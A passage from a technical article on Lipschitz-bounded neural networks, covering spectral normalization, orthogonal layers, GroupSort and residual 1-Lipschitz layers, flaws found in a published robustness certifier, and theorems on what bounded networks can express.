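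Convolutions add a larger discrepancy. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Miyato and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and normalize that matrix. Its spectral norm can be lower than that of the whole convolution because each pixel enters several sums. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has a spectral norm of 1 when flattened, but the convolution makes a uniformly grey image three times as bright, except at the edges.

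Cisse and colleagues show that, for one-dimensional signals, a kernel covering w positions can stretch its input by up to √w times the norm of the flattened matrix. The same reasoning gives a factor of up to 3 for a 3-by-3 kernel, and up to 2 for a 4-by-4 kernel that moves two pixels at a time. Miyato and colleagues' discriminator has four of these 3-by-3 layers and three of these 4-by-4 layers, so its true bound could be 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 even if every flattened matrix has norm one. They note that the difference is a fixed factor, which matters little for stabilizing a discriminator. But a certificate that ignored this factor could overstate the certified radius by up to 648 times. Dividing by the factor, as Cisse and colleagues do, or running power iteration on the convolution itself avoids the problem.

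### What happens to the other directions

Methods that limit the spectral norm differ in how they treat the smaller singular values. The table shows each method's effect on diag(2, 0.5), for one layer and for three identical layers in a row.

| Operation | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0.5 | 8 and 1/8 |
| Normalization | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 1/64 |
| Capping at one | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1/8 |
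| Orthogonalization | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Normalization divides everything by 2, so it further shrinks a direction that was already shrinking. After three layers, a difference between two inputs along that direction is 1/64 of its original size. The gradient shrinks by the same factor on its way back, which makes it harder for the early layers to learn about that direction.

Orthogonalization prevents this loss, but Miyato and colleagues object that setting all singular values to one destroys the information in them, since a layer can no longer weight one direction more heavily than another. Capping is a compromise that lowers only the singular values above the limit.

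In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) developed a fast version of capping. Computing every singular value after each update would be slow, so they use polynomials with only odd powers, which, like the Parseval step, act directly on the singular values. Their "soft cap" applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³. The two cubic terms almost cancel for small singular values but not for large ones.

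The soft cap guarantees a bound only if one knows how much an update can increase the spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues therefore pair it with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. If W has a norm of at most 1 before an update, its norm is at most 1 + η after it. Choosing an α that reduces 1 + η to 1 then keeps the norm at or below 1. With η = 0.01, for example, α needs to be about 0.058. The soft cap then lowers a singular value of 1.01 to 1.00, but lowers a value of 0.5 only to 0.4997.

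Ordinary weight decay also gives a strict bound on the spectral norm with Muon. One step of decay at strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − λη, and the update then adds at most η to the norm. A norm of at most 1/λ therefore stays at most 1/λ, because (1/λ)(1 − λη) + η = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. AdamW, a more common optimizer, has no such guarantee because nothing fixes the spectral norm of its updates. For AdamW, Newhouse and colleagues tried resetting only the largest singular value at each step, but this doesn't guarantee a bound either, because several singular values can grow at once.

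### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

A parameterization can make a matrix orthogonal without any correction after the update. Let θ be a square matrix of free parameters, and let A = θ − θᵀ. Then Aᵀ = −A, so A is skew-symmetric. Two standard methods turn A into an orthogonal matrix.

The matrix exponential is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing the series for exp(A) replaces A with Aᵀ, which equals −A, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A). Because A and −A commute, exp(−A) exp(A) is the identity, just as e⁻ᵃeᵃ = 1 for numbers. So exp(A) is orthogonal.

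The Cayley transform uses an inverse instead of an infinite series:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. If (I + A)x were zero for some vector x, then xᵀx + xᵀAx would be zero as well. But xᵀAx is always zero for a skew-symmetric A, because transposing this number changes its sign. So xᵀx is zero, and x must be the zero vector. To see that Q is orthogonal, transpose it to get Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Then

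QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, so one can swap them, and everything cancels to leave I.

For example, let A have rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The Cayley transform gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Larger entries give larger rotations, but none reaches a half-turn. Trockman and Kolter (2021) explain in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* that, in general, the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some vector, which also rules out mirror reflections. Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and minus ones would make the missing matrices available, but an optimizer can't adjust these signs gradually. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and saw no improvement.

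A formula can also guarantee a condition weaker than orthogonality, namely that the weight matrix never lengthens a vector. The "almost-orthogonal layer", or AOL, does this by dividing each column of θ by an easily computed number. In the version that Brau and colleagues give, the weight matrix is θD^(−1/2), where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is then at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This is a standard sufficient condition for xᵀ(D − θᵀθ)x never to be negative, which implies that the weight matrix never lengthens a vector.

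If the columns of θ are perpendicular, AOL gives an orthogonal matrix, so diag(2, 0.5) becomes the identity. If they aren't perpendicular, the resulting matrix shrinks some directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) becomes one with singular values of 1 and about 0.41. AOL needs no iteration or matrix inverse, so its bound doesn't depend on an estimate converging.

### Convolutions in the frequency domain

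A convolution can be written as an ordinary matrix, but for a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels, that matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. The Cayley transform would require inverting a matrix of that size at every training step, which would be impractical.

Trockman and Kolter avoid this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. A circular convolution, one that wraps around at the image's edges, never mixes patterns of different frequencies. If the image has one channel, the convolution just multiplies the strength of each pattern by a number. If it has 64 channels, the convolution multiplies the 64 strengths at each frequency by a 64-by-64 matrix of complex numbers. Their layer therefore works in four steps:

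1. Apply the Fourier transform to the image and the kernel.
2. At each frequency, subtract from the kernel's matrix its conjugate transpose, the complex version of the transpose.
3. Apply the Cayley transform of the result to the image's values at that frequency.
4. Transform back to an ordinary image.

The proof of orthogonality also works for complex matrices, so the vector at each frequency keeps its length. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, also preserves length, so the whole layer does too. In the example, the layer inverts 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each instead of one with 65,536 rows. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of the number of rows, so this takes about a millionth as much.

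The layer is still substantially slower than an ordinary convolution. It wraps around at the image's edges, and it can't skip pixels to produce a smaller image, because skipping discards information and so has no inverse. To shrink images, Trockman and Kolter rearrange blocks of pixels into extra channels, which preserves all the information. The original kernel may be small, but the orthogonal one usually spreads over the whole image. Brau and colleagues point out that it therefore takes less computation to keep the multiplication in the frequency domain after training as well, with one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per layer.

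The exponential is an alternative that doesn't need Fourier transforms. Each power of A in the series applies a skew-symmetric convolution once more, so a skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) layer adds up the first few terms directly. The truncated series is only approximately orthogonal, and the layer has to recompute it for every input, so adding terms for greater precision slows the network in use as well as in training.

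### Nonlinear functions that preserve length

Orthogonal layers alone can't stop the gradient from shrinking, because the nonlinear functions between them can shrink it. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative numbers, so it blocks the gradient at every negative entry. Suppose half the entries are negative in each layer and the gradient is spread evenly over all the entries. Each layer then halves the gradient's squared length, and after 20 layers the gradient is about a thousandth of its original length. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, because no layer may stretch the gradient.

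The absolute value function is a small example of the same problem. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so normalizing both halves the output to |x|/2, even though |x| is already 1-Lipschitz.

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort in 2019 to avoid this loss. It divides a layer's activations into small groups and sorts each group in descending order. With groups of two, it turns (−1, 3, 0.5, 2) into (3, −1, 2, 0.5), whereas ReLU would turn it into (0, 3, 0.5, 2) and lose the −1. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so except at ties its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, whose singular values are all one. The function is still nonlinear because different inputs need different rearrangements. GroupSort also solves the absolute-value problem. Sorting the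 pair (x, −x)/√2 gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|. Both linear layers have norm one.

If a network consists only of square orthogonal layers and GroupSort, its Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices wherever it exists. Every small perturbation therefore keeps its size throughout the network, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is exactly zero at every depth. The product bound of 1 equals the true Lipschitz constant, so the enormous gap between them that Khromov and Singh measured in an ordinary ResNet50 cannot arise. A classifier needs to discard some differences between inputs, which it can do in layers with fewer outputs than inputs.

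### A residual layer that never stretches

Residual layers can also be 1-Lipschitz without averaging. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts a carefully scaled correction from its input:

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

Here θ is a free matrix, ‖θ‖ is its spectral norm, and b is a bias. The same weights appear inside the ReLU and, transposed, outside it, which makes the bound possible.

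To prove that the layer never stretches a distance, take two inputs and let d be the difference between them. Let g = θd be the difference between the two vectors that enter ReLU, and let s be the difference between the two vectors that leave it. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never widens the gap between them. Each entry of s therefore has the same sign as the matching entry of g (or is zero) and is no larger in size, so g·s ≥ ‖s‖². The two outputs of the layer differ by d − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀs, and the squared length of this difference is

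‖d‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) g·s + (4/‖θ‖⁴) ‖θᵀs‖².

The middle term subtracts at least 4‖s‖²/‖θ‖². The last term adds at most the same amount, because θᵀ stretches s by a factor of at most ‖θ‖. The sum is therefore at most ‖d‖², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is therefore 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. When x is negative, ReLU alone would output zero, but this layer passes x through unchanged. This affects which functions a bounded ReLU network can approximate, as the next section explains.

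CPL needs the spectral norm of θ, which is usually estimated by power iteration. A later variant, SLL, replaces ‖θ‖² with a diagonal matrix computed the same way as AOL's D, which gives a valid bound without iteration. Although neither CPL nor SLL layers have to be orthogonal, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that AOL, CPL and SLL layers all become nearly orthogonal when trained for certified robustness. This suggests that the networks benefit from preserving the length of vectors even when the formula allows them to shrink it.

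### An optimizer that stays on the orthogonal matrices

A parameterization is part of the network, so each training step has to compute it in the forward pass and differentiate through it in the backward pass. Hu and colleagues avoid this extra computation in LipNeXt, an image classifier, by using the orthogonal matrices directly as weights and changing how the optimizer updates them.

An ordinary gradient step would move the weight matrix X out of the set of orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, for example, the rotations form a circle, and a straight step along the tangent ends outside it. LipNeXt's optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set, converts the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, and replaces X with X exp(A). Both X and exp(A) are orthogonal, so their product is too.

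Calculating the exponential exactly would take a lot of computation, but a large network learns with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series are nearly enough. LipNeXt uses the terms up to A² if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, up to A³ if it is below 0.25, and up to A⁴ if it is below 1. Hu and colleagues report that this adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

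A two-dimensional rotation shows how quickly the error shrinks as A gets smaller. If A has entries −a and a off the diagonal and zeros on it, I + A + A²/2 stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). The stretch is almost 12% at a = 1, but only about one part in a billion at a = 0.01. SOC can't use this approximation in the same way, because it takes the exponential of the full parameters, which needn't be small.

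Small errors can still accumulate. At the largest A for which LipNeXt uses only the terms up to A², one update can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million. If 10,000 updates all stretched it in the same direction, the total would be about 0.2%. To prevent this drift, the optimizer resets all singular values to one after every epoch (one pass through the training data), which takes a full singular value decomposition of each matrix.

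The optimizer also averages recent updates to make training more stable. It averages the small matrices A rather than the weights, because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of I and −I is the zero matrix.

This optimizer handles square matrices but not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. It moves some channels of the image one pixel to the left, others to the right, up or down, and leaves the rest in place. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the vector's length and has no parameters to learn. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels before the shift, and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of channels. The block ends with another orthogonal matrix and a nonlinear function that takes the absolute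 value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

Hu and colleagues prove that a circular convolution of a single channel with a small kernel preserves length only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, possibly with a sign change. The one-dimensional case shows why. A linear map that preserves length also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular. Two signals that are each equal to 1 at one position and zero elsewhere are perpendicular if those positions differ, and a kernel (p, q, r) turns them into two shifted copies of itself. Copies two positions apart overlap in one place, so they are perpendicular only if pr = 0. Copies one position apart require pq + qr = 0. Together, these conditions leave at most one non-zero weight. The theorem covers only convolutions that treat each channel separately. Trockman and Kolter's layer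 mixes channels at every frequency, so it can represent many more length-preserving convolutions.

### Does the bound hold in running code?

All these proofs assume exact numbers, but a program stops its iterations early and rounds its results. Apart from rounding, power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm but never overestimate it, because its estimate is the length of Wv for a single unit vector v, and the spectral norm is the largest such length over all unit vectors. For example, dividing diag(2, 0.5) by the first-round estimate of 1.904 leaves a matrix with norm 1.05 instead of 1. A CPL layer divides by the square of the norm, so an estimate 5% too low can let the layer stretch distances by almost 22%. A certificate based on such an estimate would give a larger radius than the network actually has.

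Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates. Because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, computing it after n rounds and taking the square root n times gives an upper bound. For diag(2, 0.5), whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.062 at the start, 2.002 after one round and 2.000004 after two. For a matrix with up to 128 non-zero singular values, the bound is at most 11.3 times the spectral norm at the start and at most 0.12% above it after 11 rounds.

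In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws that an attacker could exploit in the published code for GloRo, a training method by Leino and colleagues. GloRo estimates the network's Lipschitz bound during training and adds an extra output that should score highest whenever the margin is too small for a certificate.

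One flaw was in the power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless unless the length is tiny, which happens when the weights are small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel, so the classifier kept its accuracy and its sensitivity. The GloRo code still reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

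Another flaw was in how the code handled ties. When it looked for the strongest rival to the winning class, it should have excluded only the winner, but it excluded every class with the same score. If all scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the prediction at any radius, even though the smallest change to the input could alter it. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all the scores zero. This worked on models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. The remaining flaw came from rounding. With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, the code calculated a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero and certified everything.

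The tie problem was a programming error that a better estimate of the norm would not have fixed. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs written in it. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. When it rounds numbers to save time, it calculates the largest error this could cause and adds it to the bound.

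On a GloRo-trained MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new certifier proved 95.74% of predictions robust to changes of up to 0.3, and the original code reported 95.76%. So the flaws made almost no difference for a network that nobody had manipulated. They matter when someone downloads a model from a stranger or when an attacker can choose the inputs. Attacks on the same network showed that its true robustness is at most 97.46%, so the new certifier's figure is at most 1.72 percentage points too low. A product bound can evidently be quite accurate if the network is trained to keep it small.

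Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, although checking each prediction afterwards took only about eight milliseconds. The certifier covers only networks made of fully connected ReLU layers without biases. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every layer.

That last gap could be wider for networks trained with low precision to save time. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Its larger versions have 32 blocks, each of which multiplies by three orthogonal matrices. If rounding made every multiplication stretch its input by 0.1%, the whole network could stretch distances by about 10%. As Brau and colleagues note, whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on the final certification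 step.

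## What can a bounded network still compute?

A bounded network may do badly at a task because no function with its Lipschitz constant does the task well, because its layers can't represent such a function, or because training fails to find one. Only the first would be a limit in principle, since better layers or better training could fix the others.

### Dividing the scores

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that requiring a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 doesn't restrict classifiers. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, and the same class still scores highest for every input, so its accuracy and adversarial examples stay the same. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) uses the Lipschitz constant itself to measure how complicated a function a network can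 represent, and by that measure a bound of 1 would be a severe restriction.

A bounded network can even have an extremely jagged decision boundary. For two classes, let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance changes f by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz whatever the boundary's shape. Béthune and colleagues trained a bounded network to fit this function for a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal outline. In another test, they assigned random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a 1-Lipschitz network memorized the labels with 99.96% accuracy.

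Brau and colleagues call a classifier whose score equals this distance a signed distance classifier. Its certified radius is exactly the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction, so no classifier with the same boundary can certify a larger radius. But nobody can write down the ideal signed distance classifier, because that would require already knowing the best boundary.

Rescaling doesn't help if the size of the output matters. For example, x² rises by 9 between x = 0 and x = 3, but a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 3. In a language model, dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change which token has the highest score, but it does change the probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 10 gives the leader a probability of about 99.995%. After the division, the lead is 0.1 and the probability is about 52%. Multiplying by 100 again would restore the probability,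 but also the original sensitivity.

In practice, nobody knows the L of a large trained network. Dividing by the product bound instead would give worthless certificates, because that bound is so loose for large networks. The rescaling argument shows that accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist, but not that one can build them from 1-Lipschitz layers and still get large margins.

### The loss and the margin

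Béthune and colleagues think that bounded networks owe their poor reputation partly to a default setting in the loss. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + exp(−yτf(x))).

The parameter τ is called the temperature, although here a higher value makes the loss sharper. The loss depends only on the product τf(x), so raising τ tenfold has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant ten times as large. An unconstrained network can make this adjustment itself by increasing its weights. In one MNIST network, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at around 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so the standard choice of τ = 1 matters much more.

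Suppose such a network gives one example a score of 0.5 on the correct side and another a score of 0.5 on the wrong side. The loss gradient pushes each score towards its correct side, with a magnitude proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yτf(x))). With τ = 1, this factor is about 0.38 for the correct example and 0.62 for the misclassified one, so two correct examples outweigh one misclassified example. With τ = 20, the gradient for the misclassified example is about 22,000 times as large as for the correct one.

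At a low temperature τ, training can therefore give up accuracy on rare cases to increase the margins of common ones. Béthune and colleagues saw this in a toy problem in which 90% of each class lay in one cluster and 10% in another. At low τ, the network treated the small clusters as noise. As τ approaches zero, training maximizes the average margin, with mistakes counted as negative margins. They prove that the error of such a classifier can be close to 50% even if the classes don't overlap. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

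A high temperature makes the loss almost zero even for tiny margins, so training does little to increase them. The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound, so when margins are tiny, even a small bound guarantees very little.

### Any answers to separated inputs

A theorem that McShane and Whitney published independently in 1934 gives the exact condition for a Lipschitz function to produce a given set of outputs. Suppose the inputs x₁, …, xₙ must receive the outputs y₁, …, yₙ. A function with Lipschitz constant at most L can do this if and only if |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair. One such function is

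f(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

Each term is a cone with its tip at one of the required outputs and sides that rise with slope L. The condition on the pairs ensures that no cone passes below another's tip, so f has the right value at every xᵢ. The minimum of several functions with slope at most L also has slope at most L.

If all outputs lie between −B and B and all inputs are at least r apart, the Lipschitz condition holds for L = 2B/r. A function with that Lipschitz bound can therefore fit any outputs in this range, including random ones, at those inputs.

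For example, suppose a language model reads either "The shop is open" or "The shop is closed" and has to answer whether customers can go in. If the embeddings of "open" and "closed" are perpendicular vectors of length one, they are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" should be +5 for the first prompt and −5 for the second, this difference must change by 10 over a distance of 1.41, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 7. The constant of the whole vector of scores must be at least 5, because a difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the vector. Differences of +1 and −1 would need a constant of only about 1.4, but the model would then give the correct answer a probability of 73% instead of 99.3%.

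This condition is necessary, but it concerns only one pair of prompts and doesn't show how to find weights that also handle all the others. The required constant also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Making them ten times as long would reduce it to 0.7, but changing the word would still change the model's output just as much.

The extension theorem shows that the bound rules out little. If all tokens' embeddings are at least 1.41 apart, any two different prompts of the same length are too. A Lipschitz constant of about 7.07 is then enough to fit any table of "yes" and "no" answers to all prompts of that length, with each answer leading by 5. The table could be random, so satisfying the bound doesn't guarantee that a function has a simple summary.

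Requiring a margin doesn't remove this freedom if the inputs have many dimensions. A ball of radius 4m in d dimensions contains at least 2ᵈ points that are all at least 2m apart. By the theorem, a 1-Lipschitz function can take any combination of the values +m and −m at these points. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so d is 3,072 and 2ᵈ has 925 digits. Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a required margin can learn from a finite number of examples, but their guarantee is useless when the number of examples needed is this large.

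### Which layers can represent these functions?

The cone formula isn't a neural network, so whether bounded networks can match it depends on their layers. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and never decreases, as ReLU does. It proves that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. So no network of this kind can compute the absolute value function, even if it is much larger than the one in the previous section.

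One experiment tested how well different networks could fit high-dimensional cones, with 1 as a perfect score. Seven-layer ReLU networks scored 0.60 with 128 inputs and 0.49 with 512. Networks that sorted their activations in pairs, the simplest form of GroupSort, scored 0.95 and 0.88. Networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00 at both sizes. In every case, some function within the Lipschitz bound would have scored 1, so the low scores were due to the architecture or the training.

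Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof requires that, for any two inputs and any pair of outputs the Lipschitz condition allows, some network produces those outputs. It also requires that, for any two networks, there are others that compute the larger and the smaller of their outputs. Sorting provides this second property directly, so simple functions can be combined through maxima and minima, much as the extension formula takes the minimum of cones.

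The theorem requires the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix after the first to add up to at most 1. It doesn't cover the more common constraint on spectral norms, because the proof stacks the matrices of two networks, which can increase the spectral norm to √2. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that networks with constrained spectral norms failed to approximate in practice.

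ReLU can also work if the layers are residual. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study the layers of the previous section that subtract a scaled correction from their input. With a weight matrix consisting of the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2), such a layer computes

(x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)).

For (1, 3), ReLU returns 2 and the result is (3, 1). The layer always puts the larger number first, so it sorts like GroupSort. The negative result doesn't apply because the layer as a whole mixes its two inputs.

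Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. In their first theorem, the network may need to be arbitrarily wide and deep. Its first matrix also has no separate norm limit, so a designer can't enforce the bound layer by layer. Their second theorem adds linear layers between the residual ones and gives explicit constraints for every layer. It fixes the width at three more than the number of inputs, or 3,075 for a small colour image, but still sets no limit on depth.

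In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) extend the first theorem to a modified transformer. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so they use a version that subtracts a limited multiple of an attention-weighted average from each token's vector. The output is 1-Lipschitz in the token being processed and C-Lipschitz in the surrounding tokens, or context, where C can be any positive number chosen in advance. The theorem again covers a single output and a closed and bounded set of inputs. Using the layers in practice requires knowing how large the inputs to each layer can get, which Furuya and colleagues say is hard to estimate.

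They treat each context as a distribution of tokens and measure the distance between two contexts by how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. Changing one token among 1,000 by a distance of 1.41 moves the distribution by only 0.00141. If the score difference in the shop example depended on one word in a context of 1,000 tokens, C would have to be at least about 7,000. With the Euclidean distance between whole prompts, the required constant would be about 7. A bound on a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance between texts it uses.

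None of the three papers fully covers networks with several outputs. Anil and colleagues cover them only when inputs and outputs are both measured in the maximum norm. Murari and colleagues can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but can't guarantee that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz. Part of the difficulty is that two vectors, unlike two numbers, have no natural maximum.

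The gap has a limited effect on classification. If each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own, a perturbation δ can shrink the lead of one class over another by at most 2‖δ‖, so a margin M certifies a radius of M/2, compared with M/√2 when the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz. The gap matters more inside a network, where each layer passes a whole vector to the next. A vector of 1,000 numbers that are each 1-Lipschitz can have a Lipschitz constant as high as √1000, or about 32.

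### Perturbations measured by the largest coordinate

Networks that apply their nonlinear functions to each entry separately do especially badly when the Lipschitz bound uses the maximum norm. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that such networks lose expressive power even with two inputs.

The task of detecting whether any of d binary inputs is 1 shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the absolute weights in each row of every linear layer add up to at most 1, and each activation is a 1-Lipschitz function of a single entry. Starting from all zeros, we switch on each input separately and add up the sizes of the d resulting changes in a given unit. For an input unit the total is 1, because only one of the switches affects it. Neither the linear layers nor the activations can raise the total above 1, so the total at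 the output is also at most 1. At least one of the switches therefore changes the output by 1/d or less.

The network must give opposite signs to the all-zero input and the input after that switch. One of the two scores is then at most 1/(2d) in size, so its certified radius is also at most 1/(2d), or about 0.00016 when d = 3,072. A network that sorts can instead compute max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2, which is also 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm but certifies a radius of 1/2 for every input.

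### The price in parameters

The approximation theorems don't limit the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit for models that fit noisy data very closely. Suppose a model has p parameters and trains on n examples with d dimensions each. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, the part that the inputs can't predict. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

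(ε/σ) √(nd/p).

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the parameters aren't extremely large, and that small changes to the parameters have only a small effect on the model's outputs. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every L-Lipschitz function is within about L/√d of its average for most inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 have this property, and the data may also be a mixture of several such distributions.

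Isoperimetry keeps a smooth function close to its average on most inputs, so it can rarely fit random labels that are half +1 and half −1. A function chosen in advance fits all n labels with probability at most roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this bound gives the law.

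MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. If we scale the images to length one and ignore constant factors, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 28 to memorize noisy labels, and a model with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 would need 47 million parameters. The law limits how small a smooth model can be, so it doesn't contradict the extension theorem, which only guarantees that one exists. The cone formula is large enough to satisfy the law because it stores every training input and its output, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Bubeck and Sellke give a similar construction to show that their law is nearly optimal.

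They also estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative, partly because images may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. The estimate assumes an effective dimension of roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the pixel count. Using a measured value of about 40 would lower the estimate to around 600 million parameters, within the range of existing networks, but they note that this value may be too low for the purpose.

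The law also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower bound for general distributions on a bounded set is proportional to n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 numbers each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, which is hardly a restriction. The law also doesn't apply to a model that hasn't memorized noise, for instance because developers stopped training early.

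### Functions that depend on every token

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough to compute it for strings of any length, even though changing any single bit changes the answer. If −1 stands for 0 and +1 stands for 1, changing a bit moves the input by 2, and a score that moves from +1 to −1 also changes by 2.

Sorting layers can compute this score. For two bits a and b, the formula

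max(min(a, −b), min(−a, b))

gives +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. If neither a nor b changes by more than δ, the result doesn't either. One can combine the result with the next bit in the same way, and so on to the end of the string. The final score is 1-Lipschitz in both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm, and it certifies a radius of 1, which is the best possible because the nearest string with the opposite parity is only 2 away.

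Transformers have trouble learning parity even without a Lipschitz constraint. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the loss landscape (how the loss varies with the weights). Hahn and Rofin prove there that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in weight space. Slightly different weights no longer compute the function, so training is unlikely to find it and tends towards functions that depend on fewer tokens.

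A Lipschitz bound could make this worse in a transformer that relies on averaging. If attention gives equal weight to 1,000 bits, changing one moves the average by only 0.002. Later layers would have to amplify that a thousandfold to turn it into a change from +1 to −1, which 1-Lipschitz layers can't do. The formula above avoids the problem by combining the bits in pairs, so that no bit's influence shrinks.

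## How much accuracy do bounded image classifiers lose?

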